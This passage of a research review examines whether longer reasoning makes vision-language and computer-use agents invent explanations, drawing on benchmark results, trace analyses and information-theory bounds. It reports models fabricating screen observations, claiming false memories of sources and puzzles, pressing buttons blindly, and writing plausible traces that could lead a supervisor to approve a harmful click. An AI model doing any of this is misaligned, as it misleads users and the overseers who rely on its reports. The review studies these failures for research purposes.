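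The instruct variant of Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 89.8% of the questions in GUI Knowledge Bench about what a marked control does, while the thinking variant answered 76.3% correctly. The thinking variant was better at predicting the next screen after an action (67.1% against 59.0%) and at planning tasks (91.3% against 78.0%). One would expect this pattern if reasoning helps to work out consequences but interferes with recognising an icon.

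In GUI-Owl-1.5, thinking raised the score on functions by 1.2 points in the smaller model and lowered it by 1.9 in the larger, and its effect on predicting the next screen was just as small and inconsistent. The drop in Qwen3-VL-8B may therefore be peculiar to that model or to how one of the two variants was run. Even a real drop on these multiple-choice questions would show a loss of knowledge rather than a readiness to invent explanations.

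### Pictures that reasoning does not clear up

The agents in these pairs are open models, much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Evidence on the newer models comes from tasks other than computer use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Questions about visual perception accounted for 73% of all the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved accuracy on them far less than on questions about text and symbols.

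The researchers included an original question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong, which partly explains the 73% share. The finding about reasoning is more useful here. The steam in the mug picture is visible, but more reasoning did little to help a model that misread it. An agent that mistakes a greyed-out button for an active one is in a similar position.

Kelly and colleagues also measured how consistent the models were, which bears on the phone study. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. When a model had to be right on every variant across repeated tries, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. Some weaker models were far less consistent, with a gap of up to 80 points between what they got right at least once and what they got right reliably. If models vary this much on questions that people find easy, a fair number of the "fixed" and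 "broken" tasks in a single-run comparison probably have nothing to do with reasoning.

Two other recent tests suggest the same about vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models on visual puzzles. It attributed 53% of them to misperceiving something in the picture, 41% to failing to infer something the picture left implicit, and only 5% to faulty abstract reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer questions about scientific images and can run code and inspect the images with tools. They often answered wrong even after inspecting an image at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored about the same, 60% against 59%. Because these are different models, the comparison is weak evidence of what more effort would do for either one.

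### Fixed, broken, or explained at greater length

Comparing accuracy scores with and without reasoning shows only the difference between the number of errors reasoning fixes and the number it introduces. For Claude on AndroidControl, reasoning fixed 113 of 2,000 attempts and broke 67, a net gain of 2.3 percentage points. The gain would be the same if it had fixed 46 and broken none, or fixed 500 and broken 454. Both variants of Qwen3-VL-8B score 33.9% on OSWorld, but they may be succeeding at quite different tasks.

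The calculation leaves out the attempts that Claude got wrong in both modes, which matter at least as much to someone worried about confabulated explanations. There were 872 of these, 13 times as many as Claude got wrong only with reasoning on. The benchmark's scoring was probably to blame for many of them, as it was for most of the attempts that failed only with reasoning on. In the rest, Claude made a real mistake in both modes, and with reasoning on it wrote a longer account before making it. Its output with reasoning was 3 to 15 times as long, depending on the test.

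Without reasoning, an agent in the warehouse program might write "Click the refresh icon." With reasoning, it might first describe the arrows, recall that circling arrows usually mean refresh, note that the user wants current stock figures, and conclude that the icon is safe to click. Both runs overwrite the morning's counts and score zero. But a supervisor who reads the second trace sees several sensible reasons to approve the click, even though none of them concerns what this icon does in this program.

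To count such cases, researchers would have to read the traces from attempts that failed in both modes and mark whether each specific claim about a control was supported. Zhang and colleagues published the traces needed to do this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could not have published Gemini's full reasoning, because Google's interface did not return it.

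## Long reasoning that defends an early misreading of the screen

In the phone study, nobody read the traces of the 872 attempts that Claude got wrong both with and without reasoning. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined traces of that kind from 293 failed attempts by three recent open models. In most of them, the model misread the screen near the start and kept that reading even after writing down some doubt about it. The models also often described things that the screen did not show. However, some other models in *TuringSpace* solved far more tasks when they reasoned for longer.

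### More effort helped some models a great deal

TuringSpace consists of 125 interactive puzzles in the style of CAPTCHAs, the tests that websites use to tell people from programs. The puzzles test spatial understanding, for instance by asking which toys stand behind another one. The agent works in a real browser, clicking and dragging with the mouse, and presses "Verify" when it finishes. The page checks the answer only once. There is no time limit, and everything the agent needs to know is on the screen.

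People solved 94.1% of the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the 16 models tested, solved 74.1%, and the small agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which did poorly in several of the earlier experiments, solved 0.5%.

Ding and colleagues then tested four models on one version of every puzzle, running each model at all of its reasoning-effort settings. Between the lowest and highest settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate rose from 29.6% to 74.4%, GPT-6 Sol's from 28.8% to 52.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 29.6% and 33.6% at every setting. With 125 puzzles per setting, chance could explain a difference of several points, but not Claude Sonnet 5.5's gain of about 45. These results are better evidence about effort than the comparisons of separately trained "instruct" and "thinking" models, because only the setting changed.

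Comparing models at medium effort gives the opposite impression. Across ten models, those that wrote more thinking tokens per attempt tended to solve fewer puzzles (r = −0.75 with log token count). GPT-6 Astra averaged 319 thinking tokens, while Kimi K3, which has no medium setting and ran at high, averaged 24,015 and solved 32.0% of the puzzles.

The two results are compatible. A weak model may write at length because the task is hard for it, and it could still do worse if it wrote less. The correlation comes from ten models that differ in many other ways, so it is weak evidence of how extra reasoning affects any one of them.

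Ding and colleagues suggest that strong models are better at concentrating their reasoning on hard problems. GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest quarter, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max wrote at most 1.07 times as much. This may be part of the explanation, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained more from extra effort than any other model, even though at medium effort it spread its reasoning almost evenly across easy and hard puzzles.

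### What happened to the wrong beliefs

The researchers needed complete traces to see what long reasoning does in a failed attempt. The makers of proprietary models do not release these, so the researchers used Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, which together failed 293 of 375 attempts. The median failed attempt contained about 11,600 thinking tokens over six steps, and the longest contained about 202,000.

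The researchers first read a sample by hand. They found that each failure came from one wrong belief, which they call the decisive wrong belief. It was either a misreading of the screen or a false assumption about the task. "Belief" here means something the model's text treats as true. The researchers then turned their observations into a prompt and had Claude Opus 5.5 label all 293 attempts.

For each attempt, the labeller received the model's reasoning in short numbered segments, the actions, the cause of the failure and the correct solution. It recorded the segment in which the decisive belief first appeared and what happened to that belief afterwards. It also looked for three behaviours that could keep the model from dropping the belief, and had to quote a passage for each one it found. One researcher checked the labels for 50 attempts against the traces and agreed with 92% of them.

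The belief appeared within the first two steps in 68% of the attempts, when the median attempt had produced only 18% of its thinking tokens. The next table shows what happened to the belief after that, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| What the model did with the decisive wrong belief | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never questioned it | 31 | 10.6% |
| Questioned it, but did not work out the right answer | 204 | 69.6% |
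| Worked out the right answer, but kept the wrong belief | 36 | 12.3% |
| Replaced it with another wrong belief | 3 | 1.0% |
| Corrected it | 19 | 6.5% |

The models questioned the belief at least once in 89.4% of the attempts and gave it up in 7.5%. Mentioning the right alternative once in a list of untested options was enough to count as questioning. Nearly all the corrections came after the screen had shown that the puzzle could no longer be solved.

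The 36 attempts in the third row are the most surprising. In these, the model reached the right answer, supported it with an observation or a calculation, and then went back to its earlier wrong answer. In one puzzle about where a falling block would land, the model calculated the correct square and stated it as its conclusion, but then submitted its first choice because it was unsure how far the block would fall.

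### Invented observations and invented experience

The three behaviours that the labeller looked for were:

- **Fabricated observation.** The model reports seeing something that supports its belief but is not on the screen.
- **Hallucinated prior experience.** The model asserts how puzzles of this kind usually work, though nothing on the screen says so, and uses this to choose or confirm an answer.
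- **Blind submission.** The model presses "Verify" while unsure, to see how the page responds or in the hope of a second try.

The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each behaviour occurred at least once. The last two columns compare the quarter of each model's failed attempts that used the fewest thinking tokens with the quarter that used the most.

| Behaviour | All attempts | Never questioned the belief | Rejected the right answer | Shortest quarter | Longest quarter |
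|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated observation | 74 | 55 | 86 | 58 | 85 |
| Hallucinated prior experience | 66 | 16 | 89 | 41 | 85 |
| Blind submission | 55 | 32 | 81 | 36 | 74 |

In one published trace, invented experience overrode a correct reading. Qwen3.8-Max had to tap the three toys directly behind a red cylinder. A purple ball rested on top of the cylinder, so it was not one of the three, but the model mistook it for a toy on the floor behind the cylinder.

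The agent considered the right answer, noting that the ball seemed to be resting on the cylinder and that leaving it out would give exactly the three toys the puzzle asked for. But it also claimed to have seen this style of CAPTCHA before and to know that the toys were never stacked, and it concluded, "I recall in these toy CAPTCHAS, stacking doesn't happen. So purple on floor." It tapped the ball and two of the correct toys, and failed.

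In another trace, the same model had to find the one gem that a runner could reach through a maze. It reported a continuous light path to the middle gem, but the picture shows an unbroken dark wall there. It checked again on the next screenshot and reported the same path.

Ding and colleagues conclude that agents use long reasoning to justify their early misreading of the screen instead of checking it against the screenshot. This resembles confirmation bias, which researchers have also studied in models answering text-only factual questions.

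### Whether longer reasoning causes the inventions

The traces show that models behave this way in failed attempts, but they are much weaker evidence that the length of the reasoning is the cause.

The 7.5% figure understates how often the models gave up wrong beliefs. The labeller had to pick the belief that decided each failure, and a model that drops such a belief before it submits will usually not fail because of it. Attempts in which a model corrected itself in time would be among the 82 successes, which the study did not label. Even if every one of those successes had begun with a decisive wrong belief that the model then gave up, the share given up would be only 104 out of 375, or 28%. The models may also have corrected any number of less important mistakes.

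The rise from the shortest to the longest quarter may occur simply because a behaviour counts if it occurs even once, and a long trace gives it more chances to occur. If a model fabricates observations at random at a constant rate *r* per token, the chance of at least one in a trace of *n* tokens is 1 − e^(−*rn*). Making a trace 2.2 times as long would then raise the share from 58% to 85%. For hallucinated prior experience, a rise from 41% to 85% would require a trace 3.6 times as long. The real differences in length are probably at least that large, since the longest trace was about 17 times the median. The models may therefore have invented things no more often per token in long traces than in short ones.

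That would matter little to a supervisor reading the trace, who would still find an invented observation in most of the long ones.

Hard puzzles could also produce both long traces and more invented explanations. The researchers compared trace lengths within each model but not between attempts at the same puzzle. Running one puzzle many times and comparing the long attempts with the short ones would remove this problem. So would changing the effort setting of an open model and labelling the traces at each level.

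There is also some reason to doubt the labels. The researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 which patterns to look for, but their list of what they gave it does not include the screenshots. Claude had to judge whether an observation was fabricated from written descriptions of the correct solution and the model's mistake. If a model mentioned a real detail that those descriptions left out, Claude could not have confirmed it. The 92% agreement is for all the labels together, and the person who checked them could see Claude's decisions, which tends to raise agreement.

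Least is known about the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 37 of the 125 puzzles at its lowest effort setting and 93 at its highest, so its extra reasoning presumably prevented or corrected many wrong beliefs, but nobody outside Anthropic can read the full traces to see how. The three open models solved far fewer puzzles than the best proprietary ones, which may not reason in the same way.

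The researchers sorted 380 failures of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon by cause. Misreading a screenshot caused 57.1% of them. None came from clicking in the wrong place, a common cause of errors in older agents. On the puzzles that show the result of every action, misreading still caused 85 of 129 failures. In one case, a model straightened a crooked photo, checked the result, judged it level and submitted it three degrees off. So even the best models can look again and still misread the screen. But GPT-6 Astra wrote so little at medium effort that long reasoning can hardly have been the cause.

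### Attention moves from the image to the text

One proposed mechanism is that a model stops attending to the image as it writes. To produce each new token, a vision-language model assigns a weight to everything that came before the token, including the pieces of the image, the instruction and its own reasoning. These attention weights add up to 1.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. The reasoning models hallucinated more on all five perception tests. They also gave less attention to the image, and still less when the researchers made them reason for longer. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also found that reasoning models give less attention to images than their non-reasoning versions do. According to *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), the image's influence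 peaks within the first few tens of generated tokens, after which the model relies increasingly on its own text.

Liu and colleagues controlled the length of reasoning in several ways, such as setting a token limit or adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue. As reasoning got longer, accuracy usually rose at first and then fell. The best length was often shorter for perception tasks than for mathematical ones. Removing the content of the reasoning altogether also lowered accuracy. The models were small and their traces ran to a few hundred tokens, so we can't infer the best length for a model like Kimi K3 from these results. The researchers also note that models not built on Qwen2.5-VL might behave differently.

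The image's share of attention also falls partly because a longer reasoning trace spreads the same total over more text. That share could fall without the model making more mistakes.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*. They let models reason about a picture, then swapped it for a very similar one with a different correct answer. They added a sentence to the reasoning trace, in the model's voice, saying that it would check the image again, and let the model continue. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B got 88.8% of the questions right when it saw only the second picture, but 34.1% after a swap. The instruct version fell much less, from 81.1% to 61.3%.

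Two further tests help to explain the drop. Accuracy fell steadily as Shi and colleagues kept more of the earlier trace. They also doubled the weight on the image in a smaller thinking model, which raised its accuracy after a swap from 36.6% to 54.8%. Too little attention to the image therefore seems to cause some of the errors, though the model still scored far below the 76.0% it reached without a swap.

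Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, used the same picture pairs to find out which part of the earlier trace leads models to give answers that don't fit the new picture. In 16 models, they removed the sentences that stated observations, quantities and deductions about the first picture. This raised the share of answers that fitted the new picture by 44 percentage points more than removing the same amount of other text. The content of the earlier trace apparently matters more than its length.

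Swapping pictures is an artificial test, because a model's image would not normally change partway through its reasoning. But Fan and colleagues found a similar effect with ordinary mistakes. Four Qwen3-VL models corrected 21% to 42% of their errors when their context included their own faulty reasoning, compared with 46% to 61% when it didn't.

This fits the TuringSpace traces well. After Qwen3.8-Max wrote that it could see a light path to the gem, it could build on that sentence in every later step.

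In the swapping experiment, when the user told the large thinking model to look again, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%, even with all its earlier reasoning still in place. A computer-use agent gets something similar after every action, when a new screenshot arrives as a new message. If failing to look were the whole problem, these screenshots should have corrected more of the misreadings in TuringSpace.

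The results probably differ because the models in the swapping experiment could usually read both pictures, whereas some TuringSpace scenes may be too hard for a model to read correctly however often it looks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar case with objects made of coloured blocks. Switching on reasoning improved open models' scores for counting the colours by 13.9 points on average, but they still gave the correct number of blocks for every colour only about 1% of the time. Larger reasoning budgets lowered scores on two other tasks, and misreadings often persisted through the reasoning.

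The same study trained a small program to read the block counts directly from one model's internal image data. The program recovered all the counts for 65% of the objects, while the model got them all right for 3%, so the model failed to use information that had reached it.

### Reasoning by association

Lost attention would explain why a model fails to notice its mistake, but not why it invents a new detail. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) trace many invented details to "divergent thinking", steps in which the model moves by association from what it sees to what might go with it.

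One study divided the reasoning of R1-Onevision, a 7-billion-parameter model, into segments. GPT-5 labelled each segment as divergent or normal, and three people checked the labels. The divergent segments contained about five times as many hallucinations as the normal ones. When the reasoning contained more invented content, so did the final answer, and the model gave less than 4% of its attention to the image while writing that answer.

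The fivefold difference may partly result from how the passages were labelled, because a passage that mentions things not in the picture is easy to recognise as associative.

Ma and colleagues' attempt to reduce the errors is more convincing, because it does not depend on those labels. They measured how widely the visual support for a word *y* is spread over the image:

*E*(*y*) = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *m*

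Here *m* is the number of image pieces and *pᵢ* is the probability that the model would produce *y* from piece *i* alone. A high value means no particular part of the image clearly supports the word. Whenever the value passed a threshold, the researchers made the model less likely to choose such words.

In PixelReasoner-7B, this adjustment reduced the share of image descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 22.0% to 15.4%. Applying it only to the other steps left the share almost unchanged, at 21.8%. Invented objects seem to be concentrated in steps with poor visual support, at least when small models describe photographs.

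The hallucinated prior experience in TuringSpace looks like the same thing on a larger scale, with the model moving from the toys on the screen to supposed memories of puzzles with toys. Association can also correct an error. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes models that start from a false statement supplied by the researchers and sometimes recover. One model was given the statement that a kite was lower than a volleyball and rejected it because kites usually fly high. It relied on general knowledge rather than the picture, as Qwen3.8-Max did with the purple ball, but this time the general knowledge matched the picture.

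### From a misread puzzle to an unfamiliar control

A misread puzzle doesn't meet the first condition for a confabulated explanation, because the information the agent needs is on the screen. The agent could use this visible evidence when it reasoned for longer, so the large gains from extra effort may not apply to unfamiliar controls.

The way the models defended their beliefs may carry over more easily to computer-use agents. An agent in the warehouse program that has written "the arrows refresh the view" in its trace can reuse that claim as an observation at every later step. It can add that such icons always mean refresh, which is the same kind of argument as saying that toys in these puzzles are never stacked. An unfamiliar icon also provides less visible evidence that could contradict the agent's explanation than the ball on the cylinder did.

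The blind submissions come closer still, because some involve a false belief about a control. In one puzzle, Kimi K3 could not work out where the holes in a folded sheet would be. The page accepted only one submission, but Kimi K3 decided to guess and wrote, "If wrong, it likely resets and I can retry (there's a refresh icon)."

The task gave the model no information about what "Verify" would do after a wrong answer. The model offered a specific but false explanation, cited an icon as evidence, and pressed the button partly because of that explanation. This meets the conditions for a confabulated explanation about as well as any case in the published experiments, although the model hedged with "likely" and ordinary CAPTCHAs do usually allow another try.

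The study does not show how common such cases are. Its 55% rate for blind submission includes both attempts in which the model gave a false account of the button and attempts in which it was unsure and pressed the button to see what would happen. The labeller quoted a passage for every blind submission, so the researchers could separate the two groups and calculate a rate of confabulated explanations, at least for this button.

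## Why thinking cannot supply a missing fact about a control, and what can

Factual questions answered from memory resemble the problem of an unfamiliar control more than the TuringSpace puzzles do, because the model either learned the fact in training or did not. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) varied the amount of reasoning on such questions in 14 models, mostly from 2025. None of the questions involved software interfaces.

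### Fourteen models answering from memory

The researchers sampled 800 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, whose questions resemble what people type into search engines. They also used all 824 questions in FRAMES, each of which requires several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

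Some models have a reasoning-effort setting and others accept a token budget. For the remaining open models, the researchers added "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop reasoning. They told most models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer more than 80% of the questions under this instruction, so the researchers dropped it for those two.

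GPT-4o mini marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and disagreed with human markers on 2 of 300 responses. The hallucination rate here is the share of all questions a model answered incorrectly, so a model can lower it by declining to answer.

Longer reasoning made little difference to accuracy in most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest but answered correctly about as often. The clearest exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models, which gained over 6 percentage points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The smaller budget had often cut off their reasoning partway through.

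False answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's hallucination rate rose by more than 15 points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. Most of the other models showed no steady trend, but the rate fell for two of them, by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

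### More answers, or fewer

Zhao and colleagues examined the questions that a model answered incorrectly with more reasoning but not with less. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95.0% of these questions at low effort and had answered the other 5% correctly.

The two models that improved did so mainly by declining to answer more often. Grok-3 mini abstained on 93.1% of the SimpleQA questions it stopped answering incorrectly, and it answered the rest correctly. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 88.8% of such questions.

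These percentages partly reflect how hard the questions were. A model that answers few questions correctly has few correct answers to lose, so nearly all its new false answers must come from questions it used to decline. The comparison also leaves out questions that a model got wrong both times. Still, a rise of 25 points is too large to be a side effect of the method, and for gpt-oss-20b the rise came almost entirely from questions it had at first declined to answer.

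The researchers also compared models with reasoning switched off and with a modest amount of reasoning, usually a few hundred tokens. The table gives percentages of SimpleQA questions, with the no-reasoning result first.

| Model | Correct | False | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 / 41.4 | 24.5 / 14.9 | 55.4 / 43.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 / 22.1 | 82.4 / 40.6 | 2.6 / 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 / 22.4 | 29.1 / 48.1 | 58.3 / 29.5 |
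| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 / 25.9 | 37.5 / 46.3 | 39.5 / 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 / 3.3 | 77.1 / 30.0 | 19.1 / 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 / 3.4 | 48.6 / 33.1 | 47.4 / 63.5 |

A little reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy and reduced its false answers, so the model evidently held many facts that it could not produce immediately. Qwen3-8B did not become more accurate with reasoning, but it declined to answer much more often. GPT-5 mini also declined far more often with a little reasoning, though its false answers rose again with much more. For at least some of these models, then, whether more reasoning raises or lowers hallucination depends on how much reasoning the model has already done.

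Instructions also affected how often models gave false answers. When the researchers stopped telling models they could decline to answer, Qwen3-8B gave false answers to more than 90% of the SimpleQA questions, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to more than 70%. The standard OSWorld prompts included an instruction to try their best before reporting failure, which probably has a similar effect on agents.

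Another way to use more computation is to sample several answers and take the most common one. Voting among 15 answers reduced false answers in all five models tested this way, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini, again mostly by increasing abstention. Voting would help less when a model misreads an icon the same way every time.

### How a guess turned into a memory

The computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research, in 1993. When asked for the year at low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, wrote that it was uncertain, and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested 2008 and 2004 before settling on 2005. Before giving that answer, it wrote that it recalled reading an announcement from that year, that his CV probably listed the award, and that the list on the association's website included his name.

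The model had no access to the website or the CV. It also wrote that AAAI had begun naming Fellows in 2001, and this second false claim ruled out the right answer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did something similar when asked, without search access, about the bond set in a Florida criminal case in 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, it declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it reported that CNN, the *New York Times* and summaries of court documents all put the bond at $2 million, when it was actually $3,000.

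Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias and report that wrong answers appear earlier in longer traces. When gpt-oss-20b answered SimpleQA questions wrongly, its answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But these positions are relative to trace length, and the model's reasoning on SimpleQA grew more than eightfold, so the answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. The model also wrote much more after finding its answer, and some of that extra text was invented support, like the fabricated observations in TuringSpace.

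### The limit on reasoning alone

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why extra reasoning improved accuracy so little. It starts from what they call an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday. A question *c* has *m* possible answers, and the correct one, *A*, is equally likely to be any of them. Neither the question itself nor the answers to other questions help identify it.

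Let *p* be the trained model, *T* everything it writes while reasoning, and *R* its final answer. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *X* | *c*) measures how much learning *X* would reduce one's uncertainty about the correct answer, given the question. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. The three quantities then obey

*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *p* | *c*)

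Thinking can't supply a missing fact about a control because of the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The correct answer can affect the model only through training. After that, each new word in the reasoning trace depends only on the model, the question, the words already written and chance, so the trace can't contain more information about the correct answer than the model does. The final answer comes from the trace, so it can't contain more than the trace does. The same limit applies to a vote among many samples, since they all come from the same model.

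A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

P(*R* ≠ *A* | *c*) ≥ 1 − (*I*(*A*; *p* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*

The left side is the probability that the final answer is wrong, counting abstention as an error. If the model knows nothing about the fact, *I*(*A*; *p* | *c*) is zero, and the minimum error depends only on the number of possible answers. With a million possible answers, the minimum is about 95%, however long the model reasons.

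Neither result predicts how often a model will choose to answer. That has to be measured, and the experiments produced conflicting results. But if accuracy can't exceed a low limit, a model that answers more questions must give more false answers.

### An icon with eight possible functions

Zhao and colleagues do not apply their argument to interfaces. The example below does so with invented numbers.

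Suppose an unlabelled icon is equally likely to have any of eight functions, and neither the screen nor the model's training offers any evidence about which one it has. In base 2, log 8 is 3 and log 2 is 1, so the bound gives a minimum error of 1 − 1/3, or about 67%.

Guessing at random would be wrong seven times in eight, or 87.5% of the time, and no strategy can do better when the model has no information. Fano's inequality gives a lower minimum because it is loose when there are few possible answers.

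Suppose the agent names a function for 40% of such icons at low effort and 90% at high effort. The table shows the results if its guesses are no better than chance at either level.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Names the right function | 5% | 11.25% |
| Names a wrong function | 35% | 78.75% |
| Declines to say | 60% | 10% |

Accuracy has more than doubled, so a benchmark that counted only correct answers would show a clear improvement. But the agent has no more information about the icons than before, and it now describes more than three quarters of them incorrectly. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, false answers and abstentions together.

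### Where the example breaks down

Real icons rarely have eight equally likely functions, because designers follow conventions. If one function had a probability of 65% and the other seven had 5% each, an agent that always chose the most likely one would be wrong 35% of the time. A version of the bound for unequal probabilities gives a minimum error rate of about 31%. Reasoning could help an agent recall the convention and so lower its error rate to 35%, but no lower, because reasoning can't show whether this particular program follows the convention.

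Conventions can also mislead. In the *AutoGUI-v2* benchmark (2026), models choose from several options to predict what will happen if someone operates a marked part of the screen. Some of the wrong options come from parts that look similar but work differently. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often chose these options and also had trouble with uncommon actions.

A model usually knows something about a control. The best models of 2025 identified about 84% of the controls in GUI Knowledge Bench. A model may have read a program's manual in training and recall it only after some thought, just as GPT-5 recalled many SimpleQA answers only after thinking. The screen may also contain clues that take several steps to interpret, such as the group of buttons in which an icon appears.

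Zhao and colleagues call a task compute-limited if the model has enough information but has not fully used it, so more reasoning can help. In an information-limited task, the model lacks a fact it needs, and reasoning alone is not enough. Most controls that an agent meets probably belong to the first kind, but an icon found in only one program, with no label and no published documentation, belongs to the second.

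An agent can't always tell which kind of task it is facing, and hovering over the icon can change a task from one kind to the other. With an unfamiliar control, extended reasoning is most useful when it helps the agent notice that evidence is missing and go and get it.

### Reasoning with a search tool

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of new evidence directly by giving GPT-5 mini 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. In one question, the model has to name a 1980s animated film from clues about someone who shares a name with the author of an article about the film.

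With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, the model used almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens, but its accuracy did not change and its false answers rose by more than 10 points.

The same model and questions produced opposite results, which is the study's strongest evidence that access to information determines whether reasoning helps. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of thinking from that of searching. The model probably also ran more searches at the higher effort setting, so some of the gain may come from extra evidence instead of better use of it. Both explanations are consistent with the mathematical limit, which now depends on the information available from the model and the search tool combined.

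In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about agents in general, drawing on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication. If an agent can't get enough information to correct its errors, better decision-making won't fix the problem. They recommend that agents treat their beliefs about a program as hypotheses and test them with low-stakes actions before taking high-stakes ones.

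### Reading about a control

The evidence that is easiest to get is often in the interface itself. *Tactile* (2026) explains that accessibility data can give a control's name, role, description and current state, and that an agent can read the state again after acting to check whether, for example, a checkbox changed. But developers leave out many of these descriptions, especially for icons. Hovering can reveal a tooltip, and in *Learn from Move*, agents that could hover learned to find items they would otherwise have had to guess at.

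A program's manual can supply missing facts about its controls. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGE, a system that searches the manual for the sections most relevant to the task. A planning model reads those sections and the first screenshot, then writes a step-by-step plan that names buttons and keyboard shortcuts. A smaller agent follows the plan but chooses each click based on what is on the screen.

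MAGE improved the success rates of two small agents, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and EvoCUA-8B, across six applications. Five of the applications came from OSWorld, whose tasks may have been in the agents' training data. For the sixth, the workplace chat program Slack, the researchers wrote 30 new tasks. MAGE also trains the agents on tasks that a model derives from the manual, because a manual may describe a different version of the program or a feature that the user's account can't access.

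Stronger models may gain less from documentation. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) compared four models on eight desktop applications, including GIMP and Blender, with and without the official documentation. With it, success rose by 1.4 points for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 1.1 to 1.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. These agents worked through programming interfaces instead of the screen, so the results are weak evidence about icons.

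There are at least two plausible reasons for this result. The applications are well known, and the models had probably seen much of the documentation in training, so the files would have added little. The agents were also instructed to consult the documentation when uncertain, and an agent that has confabulated an explanation may not register any uncertainty.

Whether documentation helps also depends on how it is written. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined how Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the manuals of two business programs. Task-oriented pages for one of them, ERPNext, supplied internal names that the agent could not have found by exploring. Reference pages written for people sometimes led agents to adopt needlessly complicated strategies and spend much of their budget on reading.

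### Watching what a control does

An agent can also learn what a control does by operating it and comparing the screen before and after. *AutoGUI* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method to label controls on websites and in Android apps. Software clicked or hovered over each control and recorded which lines of the accessibility tree appeared, disappeared or stayed the same. The language model Llama-3-70B then described the control's function. For instance, if a click made a column of new buttons appear, the control was probably a drop-down menu.

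The researchers filtered the descriptions in three stages. Simple rules first removed obvious failures such as blank pages. Llama then scored how much each change revealed about the control, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring 30%. Finally, two models checked each description against the change, and the researchers kept only those that got full marks from both. They compared these stages on 145 samples, 46 of which were invalid, for example because the page had not loaded properly. The table shows the share of correct descriptions among the samples that each method kept.

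| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Llama, no filtering | 64.5% |
| Rules | 83.1% |
| Rules and scoring by Llama | 94.4% |
| Rules, scoring and one checking model | 96.0% |
| Rules, scoring and two checking models | 96.7% |
| Trained human annotator | 95.5% |

The unfiltered result is the most relevant to confabulation. About 68% of the samples were valid, so Llama would have scored close to 64.5% by describing nearly all of those correctly and getting all the invalid ones wrong. Going by these numbers, Llama was good at interpreting informative changes, but it usually described a function even when the change revealed nothing about the control.

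Li and colleagues give the example of a "view more" button that leads to a login page because the site requires an account. A model that relies on the observed result could infer that the button is for logging in.

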